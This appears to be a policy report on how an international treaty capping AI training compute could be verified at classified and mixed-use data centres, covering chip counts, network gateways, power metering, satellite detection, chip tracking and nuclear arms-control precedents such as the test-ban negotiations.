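| Question | What the answer settles | What it gives away at a security site |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips, and of what type? | The most the site could train in a given time | How much computing the state could mobilise in a crisis |
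| How do the chips connect? | Whether they could all work on one large model | Bottlenecks, and so where sabotage or a shortage of parts would hurt most |
| How busy are they, and when? | Whether there was time for a hidden run | The work schedule, including any surge before an operation |
| What were the jobs, and for whom? | Whether heavy use was training or something else | Which agencies use the site, and for what |

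To enforce a cap, though, an inspector only needs to know whether the site stayed under it. Most of the methods below are meant to reveal that and nothing else.

### What nuclear inspectors worked out

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem with warheads. A radiation detector beside a warhead can confirm that it contains plutonium, but the full reading also gives clues to the weapon's design. One solution is to take a less detailed measurement. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles had equipment that could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the host's work, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

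An information barrier measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon and Britain played the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so the device was not tested on a real warhead. The exercise showed that a host could escort inspectors through sensitive buildings and let them follow a sealed container without exposing what was in it. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors can see. The hardest problem was trusting the device, because the host feared that it might store secrets and the inspectors feared that the host had rigged the light. The two sides can reduce both risks by building several copies and choosing at random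 which to use and which to take apart.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine without recording its design. Inspectors fire neutrons through the warhead at a bank of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the count that a genuine warhead would bring up to a fixed total. If the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would add 300 at one detector, the host loads 700 there. A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to 1,000, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake leaves some detectors above or below that total. The inspectors also decide at random which set of detectors to use with the suspect warhead and which to use with a reference warhead they already trust, so a host who had loaded a set to suit a fake would risk being caught. The 2014 work was a simulation. A laboratory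 test in 2016 distinguished between different arrangements of small metal cubes, but it did not involve a warhead.

The neutron test compares an object with a known one. Checking a training limit is harder because inspectors must confirm a total and rule out work that the host never mentioned. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* points out that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. A compute limit avoids some of that difficulty because chips and electricity can be physically measured.

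### Counting chips under managed access

Counting chips needs no new technology. The host declares how many chips are in each hall and escorts inspectors to the racks under managed access, which chemical-weapons inspectors already accept. The inspectors count the chips, check their types and install cameras to show whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if states let them in.

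Inspectors can sometimes rule out a large training run by counting a site's chips, which reveals the site's computing capacity but little else. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours of work by a single H100. A site with 5,000 H100s has 43.8 million chip-hours in a year, so it could not finish such a run in that time. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 0.7 million chip-hours, which is less than a week's work for the site, so a count would not show whether it had happened.

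More thorough counting exposes more of the host's secrets. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty, describes methods ranging from looking at equipment, through opening servers and X-raying parts, to destroying samples to examine them. A security agency would probably resist letting foreigners take parts away, because the parts may hold classified data. However, inspectors don't have to open every server. If one server in a hundred violated the rules and opening it always revealed the violation, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

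### Watching everything that goes in or out

Inspectors can learn a good deal by watching what leaves a facility. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how the United States kept a team of thirty inspectors next to a missile plant in the Soviet town of Votkinsk. For thirteen years, beginning shortly before the Cold War ended, the team watched every truck that came out. They were there to confirm that no truck carried a banned SS-20 missile, which they could do without studying the production line.

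Most of what leaves a data centre travels by cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between the site and the outside world. The gateway cleans each message of spare fields that could carry a hidden signal, then computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the host watches a copy of that link to make sure it carries nothing else. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the host to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where software checks the data against the host's account of its work without showing the data to the verifier. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, however much traffic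 the site handles.

This is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes physical monitoring of the site to ensure that no cable bypasses the gateway.

The gateway catches the results of secret work as they leave the facility, but it does not directly detect the work itself. Catching the results is a serious obstacle to cheating at a commercial data centre, because a hidden model is of little use if neither it nor its answers can leave. At an intelligence agency, however, the users may work in the same building as the chips, where they could use a hidden model without anything leaving the building. The monitored boundary would therefore have to enclose the chip halls but not the analysts' desks, so that the analysts' questions and the model's answers also passed through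 the gateway.

Information can leave a building without a cable. MIRI's study estimates that enclosures, sensors, guards and surprise inspections could limit any hidden channel to a few thousand bits per second, for less than 1 per cent of the cluster's cost. At 5,000 bits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years. The estimate comes from a three-week desk study that did not test the defences. Many classified buildings already have part of this protection because they are shielded against stray emissions.

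But a leak small enough to satisfy the inspector may be far too large for the host. If a rival tampered with a monitoring device to make it send out 5,000 bits per second, it would leak about 20 gigabytes a year, or millions of pages of text.

### Measuring power and limiting network links

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply gives inspectors evidence that does not depend on the host's chips or software. However, the energy per operation varies with the data, the precision of the arithmetic and the chip's settings, so the same reading can fit very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work could be hidden this way on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at its declared precision. That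 is a theoretical ceiling, but a schedule designed to match an honest energy total still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. With extra checks, including re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the ceiling fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

El Capitan, the nuclear-weapons supercomputer, uses different chips, but if the same fraction of 0.059 applied there, the readings would allow for up to 8 × 10^25 operations a year. That is just under the threshold in the American state laws and about 80 times the draft treaty's limit.

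How much a meter reveals depends on how often it reports. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the timing of jobs can reveal a research strategy even when the data and models are sealed, and power use is one way this can happen. Kimpson and colleagues base their calculation on total energy over the whole period, so a sealed meter that released one figure a month would support the same calculation without revealing the site's daily schedule.

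Inspectors could also restrict network traffic instead of interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry a model's answers to users, but not the constant updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but none of the code. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology.

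A group of 128 H100s working alone would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than 60 years to reach 10^26, so the method is much better suited to a high limit than a low one. It is also weaker against reinforcement learning, which can spread over slower links. It would be useless at a weapons laboratory, because simulating a warhead requires fast links across the whole machine.

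### Re-running a sample of the declared work

None of these measurements can identify what a particular job was. For that, the host records each job's code, data and intermediate results, and gives the verifier hashes of the records so that the host cannot change them later. The verifier picks some jobs at random, and a trusted computer repeats part of the work and reports whether the results match. If they do, the verifier can subtract the jobs' chip-hours from the site's total and check whether a forbidden run would fit in the remainder. At the site with 5,000 H100s, the host would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the year's chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^24.

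Chips do not always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation, so a cheat could blame a mismatch on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that a verifier who knows the relevant settings can reproduce the results of modern software for running finished models, down to the last bit. The paper does not establish the same for a training run across thousands of chips.

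Whether the method is acceptable for a classified site may depend on where the trusted computer is. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre, built and guarded jointly by the parties, that would take in secret data and release only a verdict. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and an intelligence agency would have to send its code and data to a building that its rival helped to build. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would keep the data at the monitored site, in isolated machines from different makers whose results must agree. This suits a security agency better, but the rival must then trust a machine on the host's site.

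The parties need a plan for false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. *A system overview* proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure for disclosing more and more information until they find the cause. At a classified site, an innocent fault could therefore expose more of the host's secrets than years of routine checks.

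Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a trusted computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a claim without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim reveals. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, that every step of a training run followed the declared data and weights, or that the training had some other property, such as a promised privacy protection.

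Enforcing a compute limit would need a step-by-step proof of training, which takes a lot of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an earlier judgement that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for training on this scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has a less computationally demanding goal, which is to let an auditor confirm that hidden weights achieve a claimed score on public text. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the computation needed for such a proof does not depend on the number of training steps, and for the same reason the proof cannot show how many there were. *Training Witnesses* (2026) produces a record of training that takes little computation to check, but its trusted verifier needs the full starting state of the run, which an agency may not want to share. All these proofs cover only runs the host has declared, so they cannot rule out an undeclared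 one.

### A sealed data centre that releases only a statement

Aarne and Petrie's tamper-resistant processors would let an isolated data centre release only a short statement, such as "no training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP this quarter". The host can read the statement before releasing it. If the hardware works, a rival learns less from the statement than from a chip count, because the statement doesn't have to reveal the size of the site.

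Relying on a device recreates the problem that Britain and Norway had with their light. Governments have reason to be suspicious of such devices. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, and the system would lock if the two gave different results. They also want international oversight of the factories, including detailed tests on about one device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them at that rate.

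A correct signature does not fully prove compliance either. *Privacy Foundations* points out that this kind of hardware evidence shows that specified code ran, but not that the code enforced the right rule. The parties would have to agree on exactly how the device adds up the computing used in a training run spread over several months or sites.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers basic versions of the technology feasible in the near term, using security features that commercial chips already have. But it finds that these versions need more research before they could withstand a determined adversary. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

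Even a perfect device can verify only the sites where it is installed, so Aarne and Petrie would also rely on chip tracking and intelligence agencies.

### How soon the checks could be ready

Harack and colleagues take one of the more optimistic views in a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. In their summary table, the entry for whether states can verify these rules is "no" today and "yes" after five years of such effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the entry improves only from "very limited" to "limited".

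They reached this conclusion using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might cover even very sensitive uses. They therefore intend their conclusion to hold for classified sites as well as commercial ones.

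Their plan needs the neutral data centre, continuous monitoring of the hardware and very strong cybersecurity. The sites could use the security features of existing chips or new devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop and install the external devices in as little as several months of focused work, while entirely new features inside chips would take years to spread. They say none of this will happen without political will.

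Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the same technology. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect states could eventually use all six, but cheats could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. This is compatible with the other report, which describes what a serious effort could achieve rather than the position without one.

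Research published since then has made the proposals more precise, but it does not show that the effort is on schedule. The gateway is still a design, and MIRI's defences have been studied only on paper. Power use has actually been measured, but the results suggest that one of the simplest sensors is weak on its own. A state that signed a treaty today could count the chips at a classified site and watch its gates, but it could not reliably check what the chips were doing without seeing secret work.

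### What harmless answers reveal together

Technical progress may not solve this problem because, as Daley warned, better analysis also extracts more secrets from the records that states hand over to prove compliance, including old records. A series of summary statements might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine either kind of record with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records.

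Daley therefore asks for "filterability". The information that proves compliance must be separable from everything else, and the host must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore anything else they see would not be enough.

*ZK-SR117* (2026), a bank-supervision design for checking lenders' models, calculates that each pass-or-fail statement leaks at most one bit of information. If a hundred classified sites each reported once a year, the statements themselves would release at most 100 bits a year, or 5,200 if the sites reported weekly. Publishing the measured value instead of a pass or fail would reveal more. But some bits are more useful to a rival than others, and a single missing statement from one site in the week before a war might be more useful than all the rest.

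Daley mentions recent minimal-disclosure experiments that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. He considers the method useful, but does not think the experiments establish filterability for a whole treaty regime facing a hostile state. He says filterability is still "conjecture" for monitors of large AI clusters. He also notes that no agreed safeguard can control what intelligence agencies infer from their other sources.

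This seriously qualifies the Oxford report, but contradicts it less than it first appears to. Harack and colleagues explain how a single check could hide the underlying data, and they accept that no real system would do so perfectly. Daley is concerned with what thousands of checks reveal over many years. The best response is probably to report less often, release only a pass or fail, and delete the data behind it. But less frequent reports would delay warnings. El Capitan would need about 88 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. If the run began on 1 January and the site reported only at the end of December, other states would learn of the violation nine months after the model was finished. Daley therefore wants checks during training, but these reveal the most about a site's schedule.

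### Sites that mix secret and commercial work

Mixed-use facilities are the hardest to inspect because the same chips may serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day. At a purely military site, the host can cover a room or close a corridor, but it can't physically cover only the classified work on a shared chip. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose research Daley cites, assess technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish their military uses and how deeply those uses are integrated into civilian industry. In a shared data centre, military uses are hard to distinguish and deeply integrated with civilian ones.

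If a campus serves both commercial customers and the agency, a rival can estimate the agency's computing by subtracting commercial use from the total. Suppose the campus reports that 80,000 of its chips were busy in an average week, and the rival estimates from the company's sales that commercial customers were using 60,000. That leaves 20,000 for the agency. If the total rises to 95,000 one week while sales stay level, the rival can infer that the agency has nearly doubled its computing. At a site that did only secret work, the agency could keep the same surge out of the report by declaring only the number of chips installed, but a commercial campus may have to publish usage figures for its investors or its electricity supplier.

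If classified jobs face lighter checks than commercial ones, a government could also hide a training run by classifying it, because inspectors can't verify the label without looking at the work. Applying the same automated check to every job would remove this loophole, but the agency would then have to trust the checking system with its secrets. So would every commercial customer, including foreign companies with no interest in the treaty.

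The simplest remedy is to keep classified and commercial work apart. An agency could have its own hall with a fixed number of chips, its own power meter and its own monitored cables, and inspectors could treat that hall as a separate site. Harack and colleagues, who share Scher and Thiergart's view that AI chips should be kept away from sensitive sites, also suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to undisclosed locations. With a separate hall, the agency could no longer borrow idle commercial chips in a crisis or lend out its own when it doesn't need them. That flexibility is one of the main reasons to share a data centre, but it would also let a government move a large training run out of the inspectors' sight. At sites still being planned, such as Fort Bliss, including a separate hall in the design would be far cheaper than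 adding one later.

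## Whether a hidden training programme would be noticed from outside

A state that cannot send inspectors into a rival's classified buildings can still count the chips the rival buys, photograph its building sites, intercept its messages and talk to people who have worked in those buildings. A national-security exemption does not directly block these methods. They mostly provide evidence about hardware and buildings, so they would probably reveal a secret site much more readily than the secret use of a known one.

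A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and one of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

### Counting the chips

Chip accounting compares the number of AI chips made with the number that known owners hold. The gap puts an upper limit on how many chips could be in hidden sites, though it doesn't show where they are. Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because several scattered sites may soon be able to train one model together. The supply chain is also narrow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

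Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 study uses figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. (ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes clear that these are H100-equivalents, not physical chips.) Chinese buyers held about 1.1 million of the remainder, and smaller companies and unidentified owners held about 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in three days.

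The test cluster would be about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million. To notice from the accounts alone that it was missing, analysts would have to know production and ownership with a combined error well below half a per cent. Public estimates are far less precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings of its own TPU chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The width of that interval, for this one company, is 14 times the size of the cluster.

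Noticing a hidden programme also gets harder as the industry grows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Another year at that rate would raise the total from 20.2 million H100-equivalents to more than 52 million, and the same cluster would then be less than 0.2 per cent of it. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of the whole cluster in less than five days.

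These estimates rely on company accounts and analysts' reports. A treaty could do much better by tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. The remaining errors would come from chips that broke, disappeared or were still in transit. If 1 per cent of the world's chips failed and dropped out of the count each year (an invented rate), about 200,000 chips would be lost from the count annually, twice the number in the cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, which would account for some of these losses.

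Chip accounting reveals almost nothing about the secret use of a known site, because the chips are still where they were recorded. The accounts also may not identify the user. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that chips an AI developer rents count as the cloud company's, so if an intelligence agency rented 100,000 chips from Amazon, they would count as Amazon's.

### Finding the building

When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Data centres missing from the list are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, and mostly on those that opened in 2024 or later, so its researchers have usually not looked at the missing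 ones.

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with news, company announcements or permits, then use satellite images to find the exact site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. But a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

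Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They also argue that a 10 MW data centre stands out because it fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller data centres can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

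The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is less optimistic about searching. It finds that images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. The two assessments are compatible, since a classifier may recognise a data centre in an image, but an analyst searching a whole country must also rule out all the similar buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure comes from one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it.

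The table combines their descriptions with training times at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100s at one site | Approximate power | Appearance from above | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–140 MW | Large cooling plant, usually with generators and a substation | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10–14 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building | 3 days | Nearly 10 months |
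| 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1–0.14 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | Nearly 10 months | 80 years |

The usefulness of satellites therefore depends on the limit. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a site too small for satellites to find reliably would need most of a year to exceed it, which gives other sources time to detect the site. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, a site a tenth of that size would need only a month.

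Images reveal the most while a site is being built. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from earlier that month, which showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken during construction can also show where the rows of computers will go. Once the roof is on, almost the only visible change is the number of cars outside.

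Outside analysts can also estimate the size of a site in China once they know where it is. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. At Colossus 2's present size, that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same size as the test cluster. But Horinger is a commercial site. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats public figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, and it left China out of a chart of planned expansion because it had too little information.

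### Reading power and heat

Each H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use up to 70 MW. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, which gives 140 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 10 MW per 10,000 chips gives 100 MW. An estimate of about 130 MW is therefore reasonable. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's figures for the five largest data centres work out at 81 to 127 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents, before cooling.

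An electricity company would almost certainly notice a new customer using 130 MW day and night, but it might not know what the power was for. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and some need as much as 500 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would visit any site with unexplained power use, including every aluminium smelter if necessary. A state with a national-security exemption could refuse the visit, leaving its rival unable to confirm or dismiss its suspicions.

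Estimates of a data centre's power capacity from its appearance are imprecise. For xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. Such estimates can distinguish a large data centre from a small one, but they don't show how heavily the chips are being used, because an ordinary image cannot show how fast the cooling fans turn.

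Thermal images may help outsiders notice a hidden training programme. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish sources of heat about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying whether such images could show heat from data halls, chillers and substations. If they can, they would be most useful for checking a promise to switch chips off, because an idle building should be cool.

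Satellite images would reveal much less about a site that has permission to run. Epoch AI puts the average power use of large data centres at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, so a site that switched from serving permitted models to training a forbidden one might look much the same from orbit. Measurements by Kimpson and colleagues showed that even a meter inside the building leaves considerable uncertainty about the work being done.

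### Why a military base is harder

Commercial data centres leave a long public record. In the United States, their diesel generators normally need air-quality permits, which can list the number and size of the generators. Local governments publish building plans and tax agreements, grid operators announce large new customers, and companies advertise their progress to investors. Neighbours also pay attention. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in 2025 showed 35 at the site, and public complaints followed.

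A military base may provide few of these records. Its construction documents may be secret, and if it has its own power station, no outside electricity company sees the load. The government can close the airspace to aircraft, although satellites still pass overhead. The base may already have guarded buildings, large generators and staff who cannot discuss their work, for reasons unrelated to AI, so these features would attract less attention there than on farmland outside a small town.

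The physical requirements are the same, however. A power station that supplies 130 MW needs fuel and releases heat, and the chips need cooling. Analysts who watched the base for a year or two would probably see a new power station beside a new building with extensive cooling equipment, and suspect a data centre. They would find it much harder to tell whether the computers were training a large model, processing satellite images or simulating weapons.

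Secrecy also makes combining sources less useful. Suppose permits, power records and local informants each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a site. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent. On a military base, a single secrecy order may suppress all three, so using all three may be little better than using one. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods but do not examine military bases, where the methods are least likely to be independent.

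In the United States, the existence of such a site may not be secret anyway. The Army has announced data centres for Fort Bliss and other bases, so a rival would not need satellites to find them. It would need to know how many of the chips the military controls and what they are used for, which satellite images of the roof cannot show.

### Intercepted signals and human sources

Intercepting signals is a limited way to find out how a known site is being used, because the most distinctive traffic in a training run, the updates that chips send one another, stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the traffic to and from the outside as modest and intermittent. Because a classified site's networks are isolated, an eavesdropper there would probably learn more from the conversations of officials and suppliers than from the machines' traffic.

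Ground sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. They are especially useful for underground sites, which are hidden from cameras. But someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

People could provide the most direct evidence of a hidden programme, because an engineer who has worked on a forbidden run can describe it. The draft treaty lists researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors as possible sources, and says that even a carefully compartmentalised state project would probably involve many people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a programme spread across tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit each site, and nobody could guarantee that all of them would stay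 silent.

Most of these people would know only that the site exists. A technician who installs chillers can report a secret data centre but probably not the size of the model inside it. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know about a site, the chance that at least one of them talks that year is 95 per cent. If only 50 know that a declared site is training a forbidden model, the chance is 14 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the difference is realistic, because hiding what a site is used for requires far fewer people to keep quiet than hiding the site itself.

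The draft treaty rates human intelligence and interviews as very useful to a government looking for large clusters on its own territory, but only "somewhat useful" for checking another country. The government doing the checking may be unable to interview the right people, or to tell a genuine defector from a planted one. Staff with security clearances also risk prosecution for speaking out unless the law protects them.

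Every kind of outside evidence is therefore better at revealing secret sites than secret uses of known sites, though the difference is smallest for human sources. This doesn't hold for small sites, because satellites would probably miss a building with 1,000 chips. Under a very low training limit, outside evidence is therefore weak at revealing either.

### Whether secret programmes buy traceable chips

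The draft treaty makes a hopeful claim about sales records: "even classified government programs will likely have sourced their chips through traceable channels". It offers no evidence, but the claim is plausible because very few companies can make advanced chips, and a supplier has to know how many it has delivered.

American government purchases partly support the claim. The weapons laboratories buy from AMD and NVIDIA, which publicise the contracts, and Epoch AI lists the US national laboratories among the owners in its "Other" category. But the intelligence agencies disclose much less about their purchases, and an agency that rents its chips makes no purchase.

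The rival government also has to be able to see the records. The American government can ask AMD for its sales records, but Chinese inspectors could not unless Washington agreed. The draft treaty suggests that international inspectors check samples of sales data instead of the complete records. If one chip in 200 had gone missing, inspectors who traced 600 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the missing ones. Sampling 600 sales instead of 600 chips would work much less well, because a government could have bought all 100,000 chips in a single order.

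Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' documents and public statements could help reveal hidden sites. A false chip record would be harder to sustain if the makers of the servers and cooling equipment had kept accurate records. But if the exemption covers all military procurement, it may block access to those records too.

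Chips bought before tracking began are harder to account for, and the search for them may be the least reliable part of the system. The draft treaty would collect sales records from the previous few years, but a chip may have changed hands since its first sale. The drafters estimated in 2025 that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill the test cluster. Epoch AI has made its own estimate of smuggling, but much of its evidence on diverted chips comes from public indictments and press reports, which cover cases that somebody has already uncovered.

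China's own chip industry is the most serious problem for the claim. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from domestic companies and through remote cloud access. The 90 per cent range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, a span 30 times the size of the test cluster. If Huawei sold 100,000 H100-equivalents to the Chinese armed forces, no foreign company would have a record of the sale. The Chinese government could trace the chips, but the United States would have to rely on China's account of where they went.

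Inspectors at Chinese chip factories could independently count the AI chips made there. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory making frontier AI chips could not be kept secret today because it would have to be too large and complex. Inspectors would therefore know which factories to watch, if China admitted them. But if military orders were exempt from tracking once the chips left the factory, inspectors would know only how many chips had gone to those orders.

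Most classified programmes probably leave a purchase record somewhere, as the draft treaty claims. A rival's access to that record depends on the treaty, and a broad exemption would let each government withhold the most important records.

### Whether the evidence arrives in time

Evidence of a new data centre usually appears well before the site starts operating. A data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, though Epoch AI reports that some of the largest have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years. An analyst who spotted the cleared land could therefore have a year or more to ask questions, look for other evidence and raise the matter with the other government.

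Chip accounts take longer to reveal a hidden programme. Suppose a state installs 100,000 H100s in a secret site on 1 January, starts a run of 10^26 FLOP on 1 February and finishes the model on 2 March. If the parties reconcile their chip accounts at the end of each quarter, they cannot notice the missing chips before 31 March, and they would then need time to rule out delays and clerical errors. If the accounts tracked chips in transit, the parties could notice in December, when the delivery failed to reach its declared destination.

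A whistleblower could come forward at any time, including years after the training run. Late evidence can still justify sanctions and prevent a second run, and the risk of exposure may deter a government from starting the first. But late evidence cannot undo the training, and the state can copy the finished model to other machines. Agencies that want to prevent a forbidden run should therefore put most of their effort into tracking construction and deliveries.

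That approach doesn't help with a site that is already running, because nobody has to clear land or deliver chips. A government could start a training run the day it decides to. El Capitan, a publicly known supercomputer, could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. A treaty would have to limit the number of exempt chips at such sites in advance, because outside observers could not be expected to notice a run before it ended.

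## Security exemptions in nuclear arms control

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of rival states bargaining over access to each other's secret sites. Some of its treaties exempted the most sensitive activities, while others opened to inspection the bases that the parties most wanted to hide. Few states are known to have used an exemption to hide cheating, partly because several exemptions were so broad that they left no restrictions to violate.

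### The test ban that left out underground tests

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air are easy to detect from a distance, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the site in doubtful cases.

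The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept only two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In April 1963 the Americans and British asked for seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

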